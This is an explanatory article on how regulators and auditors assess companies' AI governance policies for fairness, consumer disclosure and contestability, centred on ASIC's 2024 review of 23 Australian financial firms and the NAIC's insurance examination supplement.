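# Auditing Company AI Governance Policies for Fairness and Disclosure, and the Limits of the Method for Frontier Safety Frameworks

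## What does it mean to audit an AI governance policy?

An AI governance policy sets out how a company's staff may build, buy and use artificial intelligence, and who is responsible for the results. Banks, other lenders and insurers write such policies because they already use AI to score loan applicants, detect fraud and sort insurance claims. Auditing a policy means comparing the document, and sometimes the company's conduct, with expectations that may come from a law, a published standard or the reviewer's own list of questions. Regulators, internal auditors, accounting firms and certification bodies all do this work. A document-based audit relies mainly on a company's written policies and answers, and does not test its systems.

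The companies that build the most capable AI models write a comparable document, called a frontier safety framework, describing how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from those models. Outside graders have begun to score these frameworks using methods that resemble a regulator's review of policies.

### One lender and its paperwork

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a financial regulator, reviewed the use of AI at 23 financial firms. Its report, *Beware the gap* (2024), describes an unnamed lender that used an AI model to predict whether loan applicants would default. The model's risk score was one input into the credit decision, so a poor score could lead the lender to refuse credit or offer less of it. About ten months after launch, an internal report to a senior committee described "limited understanding" of the outside platform behind the model,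 missing documentation and poor monitoring. Staff could not explain how the model's variables affected an applicant's score. The lender kept using the model for several more months before switching to a simpler one.

This lender had no AI policy at all. Had it written a full set of documents, an auditor would have sorted them by how much each one binds the staff. NIST's *An Introduction to Information Security*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers a vocabulary that carries over well from computer security. A policy is broad. The lender might write, "We use AI fairly and we are open with customers about it." A standard is specific and normally compulsory inside the organisation, for instance a rule that analysts must compare refusal rates for men and women before any credit model goes live and every quarter afterwards. A procedure gives the steps: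 which analyst extracts the data, how she runs the comparison, who receives the result and who may suspend the model. (NIST also lists guidelines, which advise staff and leave them room to depart from the advice.)

A record is a different kind of document. NIST's *Record*, a lexicon entry taken from the quality-management standard ISO 9000, defines records as documents that hold observations, results achieved or evidence of activities performed. The lender's dated spreadsheet of refusal rates for the March quarter would be a record, as would the unfavorable report to its senior committee.

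NIST acknowledges that companies often combine these documents in one manual. An auditor has to separate them, because a policy is evidence of what management intended, and only a record is evidence that anyone acted on it. NIST also notes that more detailed rules make it easier to determine when a violation has occurred. An auditor could easily see that the lender had missed a quarterly comparison, but could not easily show that it had broken a promise to "use AI fairly".

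### Fairness, bias, disclosure and contestability

ASIC's list of key terms has no entry for fairness. When its reviewers looked for fairness in company documents, they also accepted related ideas such as inclusivity, accessibility and the risk of discrimination against individuals, communities or groups. In a review of this kind, many different commitments can therefore count as fairness.

Algorithmic bias is a narrower term, which ASIC uses for systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes, such as an advantage for one category of people that the designers never intended. If the lender's model overstated the default risk of recent migrants because few of them appeared in its training data, that would be algorithmic bias, and it would recur with every recent migrant who applied. Consumer disclosure, which ASIC calls transparency, means telling people that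 they are dealing with AI or that a decision affecting them involved it. Contestability means that an affected person can challenge the system's output or its use. It depends on disclosure, since an applicant who does not know that a model scored her has little reason to dispute the score.

Suppose the lender adopts a policy that says "Our credit models treat all groups fairly." The figures below are invented. Two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 loan applicants, and 800 people in group A and 600 in group B would repay. The model gives each applicant a high or low score, and the lender approves everyone with a high score.

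| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a high score, all approved | 800 | 400 |
| Share of high scorers who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Share of low scorers who repay | 40% | 40% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 80% | 40% |
| Share of reliable borrowers approved | 90% (720 of 800) | 60% (360 of 600) |

The model is fair if fairness means that a given score carries the same risk in both groups. It is badly unfair if fairness means equal approval rates, and it also fails if fairness means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. The lender can't close one of these gaps without affecting the others. To approve 90% of the people in group B who would repay, it would have to approve 450 of that group's low scorers, if it picked them at random. Of those, 180 would repay and 270 would default. Group B's overall approval rate would then be 85%, higher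 than group A's.

The policy sentence is compatible with all of these readings. To choose between them, management has to make a judgement about law and ethics and write it down, ideally in the standard. An auditor who only checks that the policy mentions fairness doesn't learn which reading the lender chose, or whether it knew there was a choice to make.

### Four questions and the evidence they need

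An audit of coverage checks whether a company's documents address a matter at all. One person can check dozens of firms this way, but the result depends on what the reviewer counts as coverage. A passing mention of bias and a binding rule to test for it can both count, so readers of the final tally need to know which standard the reviewer used.

*Design adequacy* is whether the rule would work if people followed it. To judge this, the auditor needs the policy's text and some knowledge of the business, such as what the model decides, whom it affects and what data the firm holds. NIST expects a policy on a particular issue to state the organisation's position, when and to whom it applies, who is responsible and, for some subjects, the consequences of a violation. A gap in any of these is a design fault that an auditor can find by reading the policy. Other faults show up only when the auditor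 compares the policy with the facts of the business. A rule requiring a quarterly comparison of men and women will not work if the lender does not record applicants' sex. A rule that staff must give every refused applicant the reasons behind her score would have failed at ASIC's lender because nobody there could extract the reasons from the model.

*Do people follow it?* Operating effectiveness concerns what people did over a stated period, so the evidence has to come from that period. The auditor would ask for the last four quarterly comparisons, see whether any gap in the figures led to action, and sample refusals to check that each applicant received the notice the policy requires.

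*Are the results fair?* Outcome testing requires the lender's actual decisions, broken down by group, a chosen measure of fairness, and a view of how large a gap is tolerable. The lender can calculate approval rates from its own files, but some measures also depend on whether the people it refused would have repaid, which it cannot observe. The bottom row of the table above can be filled in by assumption, but a real lender would have to estimate it.

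Each question takes more evidence to answer than the one before, but the answer to one does not determine the answer to the next. Staff may follow a well-drafted rule that measures the wrong thing, and a lender without any policy may happen to treat its applicants evenly. ASIC did not test consumer outcomes from individual models, so its account of the lender does not show whether the unexplained score treated any applicant unfairly.

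### What accountants and security auditors do

Auditors in older fields distinguish the design of a control from its operation. A control is any step a company takes to prevent or catch an error. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, makes this distinction in *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting. A control is well designed if it would meet its objective when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people actually operate it that way.

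By this standard, reading policies provides only weak evidence, even about design. The PCAOB expects auditors to combine document review with interviews and observation. It recommends the walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records and questions staff along the way. At the lender, the auditor would follow one loan application from the form to the score to the refusal letter.

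The PCAOB ranks four methods of testing a control from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. In the lender's case, the auditor would perform the control again by rerunning the quarterly comparison on the same data and checking whether she gets the same answer. Tests over a longer period yield more evidence than tests over a shorter one. Under the standard, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

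Reports on companies that process data for others follow the same division. Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) describes these reports for controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. For a Type 1 report, the auditor examines the design of the controls at a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor examines their design and operation over a period, typically six to twelve months. In the Cloud Security Alliance's example of a Type 2 security audit, the auditor samples departed employees and confirms that the company revoked their access and documented it. Neither type of report includes a separate finding on coverage.

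The parallel weakens in two places. Accountants audit internal controls together with the financial statements, and they have settled rules on what counts as a misstatement in those statements. But the lender's auditor has no equally settled rule on what counts as an unfair pattern of refusals. Models also change in ways that a payroll control does not. After closely examining several large institutions in late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, warned them that point-in-time checks and sampling are poorly suited to models that learn, adapt and degrade over time (APRA, 2026). Even a clean Type 2 result for the lender's score would go out of date faster than one for its ledger.

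### Who asks, and with what power

Whether a firm is fined for a gap in its AI governance policy can depend on the kind of review that finds the gap.

| Kind of review | Purpose | Legal power | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic review | To learn how a practice varies across a group of firms | The regulator's general powers to gather information | A public report, often without firms' names; sometimes new guidance |
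| Compliance check | To find out whether firms meet one particular legal duty | The law that creates the duty | Notices and fines |
| Examination | To assess a single firm in depth | Standing supervisory power over licensed firms | Private findings and orders to repair faults; enforcement in bad cases |
| Certification | To show customers and partners that a firm meets a published standard | A contract, since the firm invites the certifier in | A certificate, which the certifier can refuse or withdraw |

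ASIC's review of the 23 firms was thematic. Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), planned a compliance check for January 2026 that also consisted of reading policies, though on privacy rather than AI. National Law Review's *Australia’s Privacy Regulator Beginning 2026 With Its First Compliance Sweep* (2026) reports that the regulator chose about 60 businesses and set out to compare their privacy policies with a single provision, Australian Privacy Principle 1.4. The regulator warned in OAIC's *privacy compliance sweep to put privacy policies under the spotlight* that a firm whose policy falls short may face a penalty of up to A$66,000.

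APRA's plans for supervising AI list prudential reviews of individual firms separately from thematic activities. These reviews are close to what other countries call examinations. Certification usually uses ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. These categories can overlap. A regulator that finds a breach during a thematic review can still act on it, and ASIC said it would take enforcement action where necessary.

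### General duties and AI-specific duties

The privacy regulator could threaten fines because the law requires those businesses to have a privacy policy with certain contents. Many firms have no such duty to have a policy on AI fairness. The Australian government had planned to introduce mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI, covering testing, transparency and accountability, but abandoned them in its National AI Plan of December 2025. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) describes this as a major reversal. A briefing by the law firm MinterEllison, *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, confirms that there will be no standalone AI Act and that existing privacy, consumer, workplace and sector laws will continue to govern AI.

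General duties therefore apply. ASIC's lender must provide credit "efficiently, honestly and fairly", must not act unconscionably or mislead customers, and must have adequate systems for managing risk, whether a clerk or a model does the scoring. Anti-discrimination law covers age, disability, race and sex, among other grounds. None of these rules mentions an AI policy, so lacking one is not necessarily a breach. But ASIC expects firms to document how they comply with their obligations, and missing documentation can help to show that a firm's risk management is inadequate.

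Publishing an AI policy creates a legal risk because a firm's public statements about its AI must match its practices. A lender that advertises regular bias tests but runs none may have misled its customers, while a competitor that says nothing about testing has not.

OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) describes an AI-related disclosure duty that takes effect on 10 December 2026. An organisation under the Privacy Act must then describe automated decisions in its privacy policy if three conditions hold: a computer program makes the decision or does something substantially and directly related to making it, the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests, and the program uses personal information about that person. The policy must state the kinds of information used and the kinds of decisions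 involved.

A default score used in a loan decision probably meets these conditions even if a human makes the final decision, because the provision can cover programs that only guide or recommend. But the provision requires disclosure only in the privacy policy. It does not require the lender to notify applicants it refuses, and it does not give them a right to contest the score.

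## How did Australia's regulator check 23 firms for fairness and disclosure policies?

No Australian law specified what an AI policy must contain, so ASIC collected whatever the 23 firms had written and decided for itself what to look for. It released the results on 29 October 2024. Twelve firms had AI documents that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and ten had written something about telling consumers that AI was involved. None appeared to have set up a specific way for people to contest an AI system's output. The meaning of these figures depends on how ASIC picked the firms, what it asked them for and what it counted as a mention.

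### Choosing the firms and collecting the evidence

ASIC drew the firms from banking, credit, general and life insurance, and financial advice. It picked those that seemed most likely to be using AI, based on their business models and what it already knew. But two firms reported no AI that affected consumers, and some of the 23 were still at an early stage of using AI.

The regulator defined AI broadly, to include both generative AI, which produces new text or images, and "advanced data analytics", meaning techniques that go beyond ordinary business reporting to make predictions or recommendations. A credit score that a bank has calculated with the same statistical model for fifteen years could therefore count. ASIC included older techniques because they too can harm people when poorly governed. Under this definition, generative AI made up only 5% of the systems in operation, while 42% were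 models that sort cases into categories, mostly to predict whether a customer would take out a product. The review covered only systems that affected consumers, directly or indirectly. It left out back-office functions, investment and trading, and models that firms use to comply with laws that other regulators administer.

ASIC sent the firms notices asking for a list of their use cases. A use case is one or more models used for a particular task, such as predicting whether a borrower will default. The firms listed 624 use cases as at December 2023, a fifth of them still in development. ASIC reviewed detailed information on all of a firm's use cases if there were only a few, and on a subset if there were many. For each one, it asked which risks the firm had identified, how the firm dealt with them, and how and how often the firm monitored the model. It also asked about strategy, oversight,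 risk management, consumer outcomes and future plans, and requested the policies and other documents that supported the answers. In June 2024 it met 12 of the firms to ask for context and clarification, and relied on written answers and documents for the other 11.

AI use varied widely between firms. Eleven firms reported fewer than six use cases each, six reported between 6 and 25, three reported between 26 and 100, and three reported more than 100. The last three therefore account for at least 303 of the 624 use cases, or almost half. As a result, percentages of use cases in ASIC's report reflect a few heavy users more than the whole group. The policy counts give every firm equal weight, so a financial adviser with two small models would count as much as a bank with 150.

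All of this evidence came from the firms. ASIC could read their policies and question the people responsible for them, but it did not test how individual models affected customers. The request for information also gave some indication of whether firms could list their models, and a firm that cannot will have trouble applying a fairness policy to them. Some firms needed extra time to put their lists together, and ASIC suspected that a few had no AI inventory or had recorded their models in several registers.

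### Twelve, ten and none

ASIC worded its counts in three ways. One wording appears in the report's executive summary, the part most people read. Another appears in the fuller account under Finding 4, on gaps in how firms managed AI risks, and the third is in the media release that announced the report.

| | Executive summary | Finding 4 | Media release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 12 firms had AI policies that "referenced" fairness or related concepts, such as inclusivity and accessibility | 12 firms mentioned fairness, or a related idea such as bias or discrimination, in an AI policy, a guidance note or a checklist | Nearly half of firms had no policies that "considered" consumer fairness or bias |
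| Disclosure | 10 firms had policies that "referenced" telling affected consumers about AI | 10 firms had written requirements or principles on the subject; some of these only prompted staff to consider disclosure | Even fewer firms had policies "governing" disclosure |
| Contestability | No count | No firm appeared to have specific arrangements; some noted the idea in principle | Not mentioned |

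The fairness figure is the same throughout, since 11 of the 23 firms had no policy, which is "nearly half". But the evidence behind it looks weaker under Finding 4 than in the summary, because the "policies" there include guidance and checklists, which staff may be free to ignore. The two passages also give different examples of related concepts. On the summary's wording, a firm could count among the 12 with a fairness policy because it requires its chatbot to work for blind customers. That is an accessibility rule, and it wouldn't show whether a credit model refuses one group too often.

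The wording of the media release overstates the evidence. It says nearly half of the firms lacked policies that "considered" fairness, so a reader will assume that the rest had considered it. ASIC had established only that their documents referred to fairness or something close to it. Similarly, some of the ten firms had written only that staff should think about whether disclosure was appropriate, without saying what to disclose or when, but a policy "governing" disclosure sounds like a rule that staff must follow.

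A firm can be counted as having an AI document that references fairness or a related concept even if the document contains no binding rule. Four hypothetical lenders would all be counted, for example. The first has a statement of principles with the sentence "We value inclusivity in our use of technology." The second has a checklist for new AI projects with a box marked "bias considered". The third has a guideline recommending that analysts compare outcomes between groups. The fourth has a binding standard that requires analysts to compare refusal rates every quarter and suspend the model if the gap passes a set limit.

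ASIC noted that some of the references to fairness were only principles and that it was not clear how the firms had built them into their operations. About half of the 23 firms had changed their risk policies or procedures specifically for AI, but ASIC found that some of the resulting documents dealt only with generative AI. A fairness rule limited to generative AI would not cover ordinary credit scoring, where customers are more likely to be refused unfairly. ASIC did not publish how many of the twelve firms had a binding rule and how many only mentioned fairness, which would have been more useful than the total.

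The three results also rest on three different tests. For fairness, a firm passed if a document mentioned the subject. For disclosure, it needed a written requirement or principle, though a prompt to consider disclosure was enough. For contestability, ASIC looked for specific arrangements that the firm had implemented, and gave no credit for merely noting the concept. ASIC would have counted some firms for contestability if a mention had been enough, and might have counted far fewer than twelve for fairness if it had required implemented arrangements. The fall from twelve to ten to none therefore doesn't reliably show how much attention firms paid to each subject, though ASIC's other observations do suggest that contestability came last. Twelve firms had worked some of Australia's eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles into their policies, and these firms were weaker on disclosure and contestability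 than on the other principles.

Some firms pointed out that customers could already use their internal complaints process. This reply is partly fair, since a complaints team can look into a refused loan whether a clerk or a model made the decision. ASIC answered that customers would not necessarily know that AI was involved. It also found firms that had identified the risk of a wrong output but relied on the customer to contest it, without considering that the customer might give up on the application instead.

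ASIC's published totals don't show how many firms had both fairness and disclosure documents, or neither. Twelve firms had fairness documents and ten had disclosure documents, so between one and eleven of the 23 firms had neither, depending on how many had both. The fairness percentage also depends on whether it includes the two firms with no AI in scope, which had little need for a policy on AI fairness. If neither of those two had a fairness document, then twelve of the 21 firms that were using or developing AI had one, or 57% instead of 52%.

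### What firms volunteered and what they said when asked

The answers a reviewer gets also depend on how directly she asks. ASIC first asked firms to set out the risks they had identified in each use case, and very few mentioned algorithmic bias or indicated that they tested for it. When ASIC then asked specifically about bias, more firms showed that they had considered it and done something about it. One firm said it did not test for bias at all. Some knew their data might be biased but did not appear to check regularly whether outcomes differed between groups.

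The difference may have arisen because the firms had dealt with bias but left it out of a long form, in which case the open question made them look worse than they were. Or their staff may not have routinely considered bias, and looked for evidence only when asked about it directly. ASIC partly excuses the firms by noting that bias matters less for some systems (a model that sorts incoming documents, for instance, has few chances to discriminate). Either way, the firms would have looked better if ASIC had asked only "Do you consider bias?"

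Answers to the open question showed that some firms considered risk to the business before risk to the customer. Some verified customers' identities with models developed by overseas companies. They had noted the risk that the model would miss a fraudster, and they sent failed checks to a member of staff for review. They had not noted that a model with unrepresentative training data might wrongly reject honest Australian customers from some groups more often than others. A written fairness policy could have changed that assessment only if someone had applied it.

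Firms that bought their models from outside could also have difficulty learning how they worked. Outside vendors had developed the models in 30% of use cases, and 13 of the 23 firms relied on third parties for at least half of their models. One firm told ASIC that vendors were reluctant to provide more than "standard marketing literature" because of concerns about intellectual property. The firm could not name the technique behind some of its models. Such a firm can still use its own decisions to compare outcomes between groups, but it will struggle to explain any gap it finds.

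### Inside individual firms

The report's case studies come closer than its counts to showing whether policies worked. One firm required every model to be recorded in a central register, and had built a system to maintain the register and manage each model from design to retirement. An auditor checking coverage would have given it full marks. While preparing its reply to ASIC, the firm discovered that models were missing from the register and that staff had not complied with the system. Finding this out only required comparing the register with the models in use, without rerunning any of them, but the firm seems to have needed a regulator's request to do it.

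Another firm had introduced a requirement to consider disclosure to consumers, as part of an ethical principle on transparency. ASIC asked how it had applied this to a model that directly affected people making insurance claims. The firm replied that it had weighed the pros and cons of disclosure when it created the model several years earlier, but without any formal process. It had not applied the new requirement to models already in use.

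That firm had the kind of disclosure policy ASIC was counting, but it applied only to new models. This design fault was common enough that ASIC listed it among the general weaknesses it saw. It matters more in an industry with old systems. By ASIC's figures, 57% of use cases were less than two years old or still in development, so a rule that applied only to new models could have missed a large share of the systems customers were dealing with.

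In a third case, an insurer used an outside company's AI model to index the documents people sent in with their claims, some of which contained sensitive personal information. The insurer recognised that customers might be uneasy about a third party's AI reading their documents, but decided not to tell them about it specifically. It reasoned that its privacy policy already said it would share data with third parties, and that the data stayed in Australia. Customers did not learn that some of this sharing involved AI, or whether they could opt out.

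The insurer has a reasonable defence, because the model only helped staff find documents and a human assessor decided each claim. ASIC did not allege a breach. It presented the case to illustrate how hard the disclosure question is and how a firm might lose customers' trust. But the case also shows the weakness of a rule that only requires firms to "consider" disclosure. This insurer did consider it, so it could have complied with such a rule without telling its customers anything more.

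Firms told ASIC they were unsure how much AI had to contribute to a decision before they should disclose it, whether customers would find the information useful, and whether it was worth announcing a model that had been in use for years. These are reasonable questions, and ASIC accepted that disclosure gives consumers only limited protection. If a policy doesn't answer them, whoever is running the project decides whether to disclose.

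The lender with the unexplainable credit model, described earlier, had no AI policy to test. It had ten use cases in scope and had not given any of them a risk rating. The problem came to light through an internal report to a senior committee, in which staff wrote that the model had been stable but that the lender had only a limited ability to monitor it. That limited monitoring makes the claim of stability hard to rely on. The lender still planned to expand its use of AI and told ASIC that it would otherwise be "left behind". A count of policies would not have distinguished this lender from a firm that used no AI.

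Two other lenders, which ASIC called A and B, both used models to predict default. When an outside vendor recalibrated the scores that Lender A relied on, the lender noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and that nobody had documented the effect of the change. Lender B's weekly monitoring picked up unexpected scores, and its staff traced the cause, fixed it, and investigated whether any customers had been harmed. They found none. The two lenders' policies might have read much the same, because the difference lay in what staff did and wrote down at the time.

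The case most relevant to fairness involved pricing. A firm found that its model was underestimating the risk of one group of customers and changed the settings, which raised the prices it offered them. It kept using the new outputs even though it acknowledged that some people in the group might qualify for a lower price under other assessments it had since introduced. ASIC saw no evidence that the firm had considered what this meant for its duty to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly". On the facts given, the change may have been justified for the group as a whole but still have overcharged some of its members. ASIC could not determine whether it had, because it did not examine individual prices.

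ASIC selected these cases to illustrate its findings and did not say how common each failing was. The cases show that such failings happen in licensed firms, but not that they are typical.

### Comparing governance with AI use

A missing policy matters more in a firm that depends on AI than in one that barely uses it. A plain count doesn't reflect this, so ASIC also compared the maturity of each firm's governance with the nature and scale of its AI use. The least mature firms had not considered AI as a separate risk and relied entirely on their existing rules. Those in the middle had considered AI but left most decisions to individual business units. The most mature had a written AI strategy, clear responsibility at the top, reports to the board, and AI policies that covered a model from design to monitoring. ASIC then placed all 23 firms on a grid.

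| | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant AI use** | 2 firms. Governance lagged use: immediate action required | 8 firms. Broadly aligned: caution required |
| **Low AI use** | 9 firms. Broadly aligned: caution required | 4 firms. Governance led use: vigilance required |

The two firms in the top left worried ASIC most. They had begun using AI that affected consumers without thinking through its risks or changing their existing arrangements, which were already weak. Both were relatively small and used older AI techniques, with no generative AI in use or development. The eight firms at the top right had 18 of the 22 generative systems in use and 23 of the 26 in development.

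ASIC had expected the heaviest users of AI to have the most mature governance, but described what it found as "more nuanced". The grid does show a fairly strong pattern in the expected direction, with mature governance at eight of the ten significant users and four of the 13 light users. The timing of governance improvements troubled ASIC. Of the 14 firms that planned to use more AI, 13 were also planning or starting to improve their governance, and only one appeared to have improved it first.

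ASIC's report does not show whether the firms with fairness policies were also the well-governed ones. Twelve firms referred to fairness in their policies, twelve had adopted some of the AI Ethics Principles, twelve fall in the right-hand column of the grid, and ASIC met twelve in person. ASIC does not link these lists, so they could cover largely the same firms or quite different ones.

The grid is a better guide than the policy count to where a regulator should go next, because it accounts for how much a firm needs a policy. It is also more subjective, since ASIC did not publish a scoring rule and judged maturity partly by comparing the firms in the review with each other. One mark of the most mature group was that its members "told" ASIC they were investing in skills and resources. Other reviewers with the same files might have placed a few firms in different cells, and because the worst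 cell held only two firms, moving one in or out would change the results considerably.

### What can 12 out of 23 tell us about other firms?

Twelve of the 23 firms, or 52%, had an AI policy that mentioned fairness. If ASIC had picked the 23 at random from a much larger number of Australian financial firms, 52% would be an estimate of the share among all of them, and a statistician could calculate how far off it might be by chance.

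A standard method for small samples of yes-or-no answers is the Wilson interval. It collects every value of the true share that the sample does not contradict at a chosen level of confidence. If *p̂* is the share in the sample, *n* the number of firms, and *z* equals 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

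For twelve of 23 firms, this comes to (0.605 ± 0.221) / 1.167, or about 33% to 71%. If someone repeated the draw many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For the ten firms with disclosure documents, the interval is about 26% to 63%. Even with a random sample, ASIC could not have distinguished a sector where a third of firms mention fairness from one where two-thirds do. It would have needed about 96 firms to estimate the share to within ten percentage points either way.

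None of the 23 firms had specific arrangements for contestability. If a share *p* of all firms had them, the chance of randomly drawing 23 firms without any would be (1 − *p*)²³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 12%. So if the sample had been random, ASIC could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about 12% of firms had such arrangements, but not that none did.

ASIC's sample doesn't support any of these statements. The formulas measure only the error that comes from choosing firms at random, and ASIC didn't do that. It used a purposive sample, which means it picked firms for a reason, in this case because they were likely to use AI. Firms that use AI may be more likely than others to have a policy on it.

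An invented example shows how far the interval could be from the true share. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms are heavy users of AI and 800 are light users, and that 60% of the heavy users and 10% of the light users have a policy that mentions fairness. That is 120 firms plus 80, so the true share is 20%. If a regulator looked for heavy users and ended up with 19 of them and four light users, it should expect to find about twelve such policies among its 23 firms, which is the number ASIC found. The true share would then be far below the 33–71% interval. Choosing 230 firms in the same way would narrow the interval, but the answer would still be wrong.

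Nobody knows the size or direction of this error. In the grid, heavier users had more mature governance, which suggests that the sample overstates how common such policies were. But ASIC also relied on its own intelligence to choose firms, and it does not say what that consisted of. If some firms had come to its attention because of problems, the sample could instead understate how common the policies were.

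A purposive sample is useful in other ways. The counts cover all 23 firms, so there is no sampling error in describing those firms, and the only doubt is whether the reviewers classified each one correctly. A single lender was enough to show that a licensed firm could run a credit model for months without its own staff being able to explain it. A regulator looking for harm also has good reason to choose firms that use AI, because a random 23 might have included many with nothing to examine. ASIC turned what it learned into eleven groups of questions for firms to ask themselves, beginning with whether they know where they use AI. Those questions are useful even to firms unlike the 23.

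Purposive samples can sometimes support a cautious argument about firms outside them. If none of the firms most likely to use AI had specific arrangements for contesting its outputs, many such arrangements among firms that had barely started using it would be surprising. This is a judgement about how companies behave, with no margin of error. The argument can't be extended to the finding of twelve firms, because a middling result among likely AI users gives little basis for inferring what the rest of the sector does.

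### ASIC's own cautions

ASIC said its sample did not represent AI use in general or the sectors it reviewed. It also had not tested consumer outcomes, so it could not show whether customers had received unfair outcomes, either at the twelve firms with fairness documents or at the firms without them.

The count of 624 use cases is approximate because firms reported them in different ways. Some put one use case on each line of their reply, while some larger firms put several on one line. ASIC counted each line as one use case unless the firm confirmed its number. The true total is therefore probably higher, and the firms with the most AI were probably the most undercounted. Firms also dated their models differently, some by first use and some by latest update, and ASIC used the earlier date. Its data omit models that firms had retired before it asked. Some firms did not name the technique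 behind a model, either because they considered it commercially sensitive or because the vendor had not told them.

These problems don't affect the figures of twelve, ten and zero, which are counts of firms. Those counts have another weakness, which ASIC did not mention. It named no firms and reproduced none of their policies, so outsiders can't check the totals against the documents. Thematic reviews are normally confidential, and firms may have been more candid because of it. ASIC could still have published its test for what counted as a "reference", with a few anonymous examples of passes and failures.

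### How old are the findings?

The lists of use cases describe December 2023, and ASIC read the documents and met the firms in 2024. The policy counts were probably already becoming outdated when they were published, because 13 firms were improving their governance or planning to. ASIC does not appear to have repeated the count since. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Financial Services*, a recap of 2025, mentions a review of AI in the same four sectors that ASIC was conducting in May 2025. This may be a loose description of the 2024 review, and no separate results seem to have followed. Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence*, a law firm briefing from mid-2026, still referred readers to the 2024 report for detail. APRA's April 2026 letter to industry is not a follow-up to ASIC's count, because it drew on a different group of firms.

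ASIC has since begun new work with a narrower scope. In its August 2026 corporate plan, it committed to monitoring banks' growing use of AI for harms and risks to consumers (ASIC, 2026). On 30 September it wrote to the banks to open a formal review. *Australian regulator to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says the review will concentrate on new and proposed uses and their possible effects on customers. The review leaves out insurers, financial advisers and non-bank lenders, and may also leave out the older models that caused several of the problems in 2024. ASIC is also under pressure to ask for less. *ASIC tightens AI watch, speeds up licensing* (Martin, 2026) reports that it has promised to cut the notices it sends for thematic reviews by 15%.

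Any later count of disclosure policies would need careful handling, because the duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies takes effect on 10 December 2026. Thomsons' *From awareness to action* gives credit, insurance claims, product eligibility and customer onboarding as examples of such decisions in finance. If the number of firms with disclosure policies rose from ten in 2024 to 20 in 2027, much of the rise might come from new paragraphs in privacy policies. To find out whether customers were being told more about AI when it affected them, ASIC would have to look at what the firms sent them.

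## How do other regulators examine AI policies?

ASIC wrote its questions for a single exercise, but American insurance regulators are preparing a standard set that any state can ask an insurer during an examination. They have drafted it in public, and the industry has objected to individual definitions and columns.

In the United States, each state regulates its own insurance market. The state regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules that states may adopt. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, roughly half the states have adopted the NAIC's Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin describes an "AIS Program", the controls and processes an insurer adopts to use AI systems responsibly. An examiner in one of those states can therefore compare an insurer's documents with a published text.

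The regulators first called their questions the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that they changed the name to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, since it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. It supplements examiners' existing handbooks, and those handbooks determine which insurers receive the questions. Examiners may use it in a market conduct examination, which concerns how an insurer treats its customers, or a financial examination, which concerns whether the insurer can pay its claims. Insurers' answers are confidential.

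### The four exhibits

NAIC (2026) released Version 5.0 for comment at the end of August. It has four exhibits, and a regulator can send all of them or only the parts relevant to a particular examination. Suppose a motor insurer sets premiums with a long-established statistical model and has recently bought a second model to estimate repair costs from photographs of damaged cars.

In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how much AI it uses. It counts its AI systems in each of 13 areas of the business, such as marketing, underwriting and claims, and says how many it introduced in a recent period chosen by the regulator. It then counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that materially affect its finances, and splits each count into generative or agentic models, generalized linear models (GLMs) and everything else. (A GLM is a standard statistical method for estimating how factors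 such as a driver's age relate to an outcome such as an accident.) Both of the motor insurer's models directly affect consumers, because one helps to determine premiums and the other claim payments. The insurer also provides an inventory of its models, giving each one's risk level before any controls. If the answers show little use of AI, or only low-risk uses, the examiner can stop there.

Exhibit B covers governance and comes in two forms. In the narrative form, the insurer provides its AIS Program and explains, for example, who maintains it, what the board hears about it, and whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it. For systems that affect consumers directly, the insurer also explains whether a human is involved, how staff find and correct errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

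The checklist form is closer to ASIC's count. The insurer states whether it has a written AIS Program, then gives the document and page where it deals with each of 16 topics. The fairness topics include unfair trade practices and the risk of adverse outcomes for consumers, and a disclosure item covers making consumers aware of AI. The form tests coverage, though the page references make it easy for an examiner to read the rule behind each answer. If the program omits a topic, the insurer can write an explanation in the next column instead. A form can therefore be complete even when the program has gaps, so the examiner has to check which column each answer is in.

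The disclosure item became weaker during drafting. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*, in a late-2025 draft, required the insurer to identify how it "ensures" consumer awareness through disclosures and notification procedures. Version 5.0 requires the insurer to identify how it "promotes" awareness by those means, "as appropriate". The motor insurer could satisfy the newer wording with a policy under which staff notify customers when they think it suitable. Firms in ASIC's review had similar discretion when their policies only required staff to consider disclosure.

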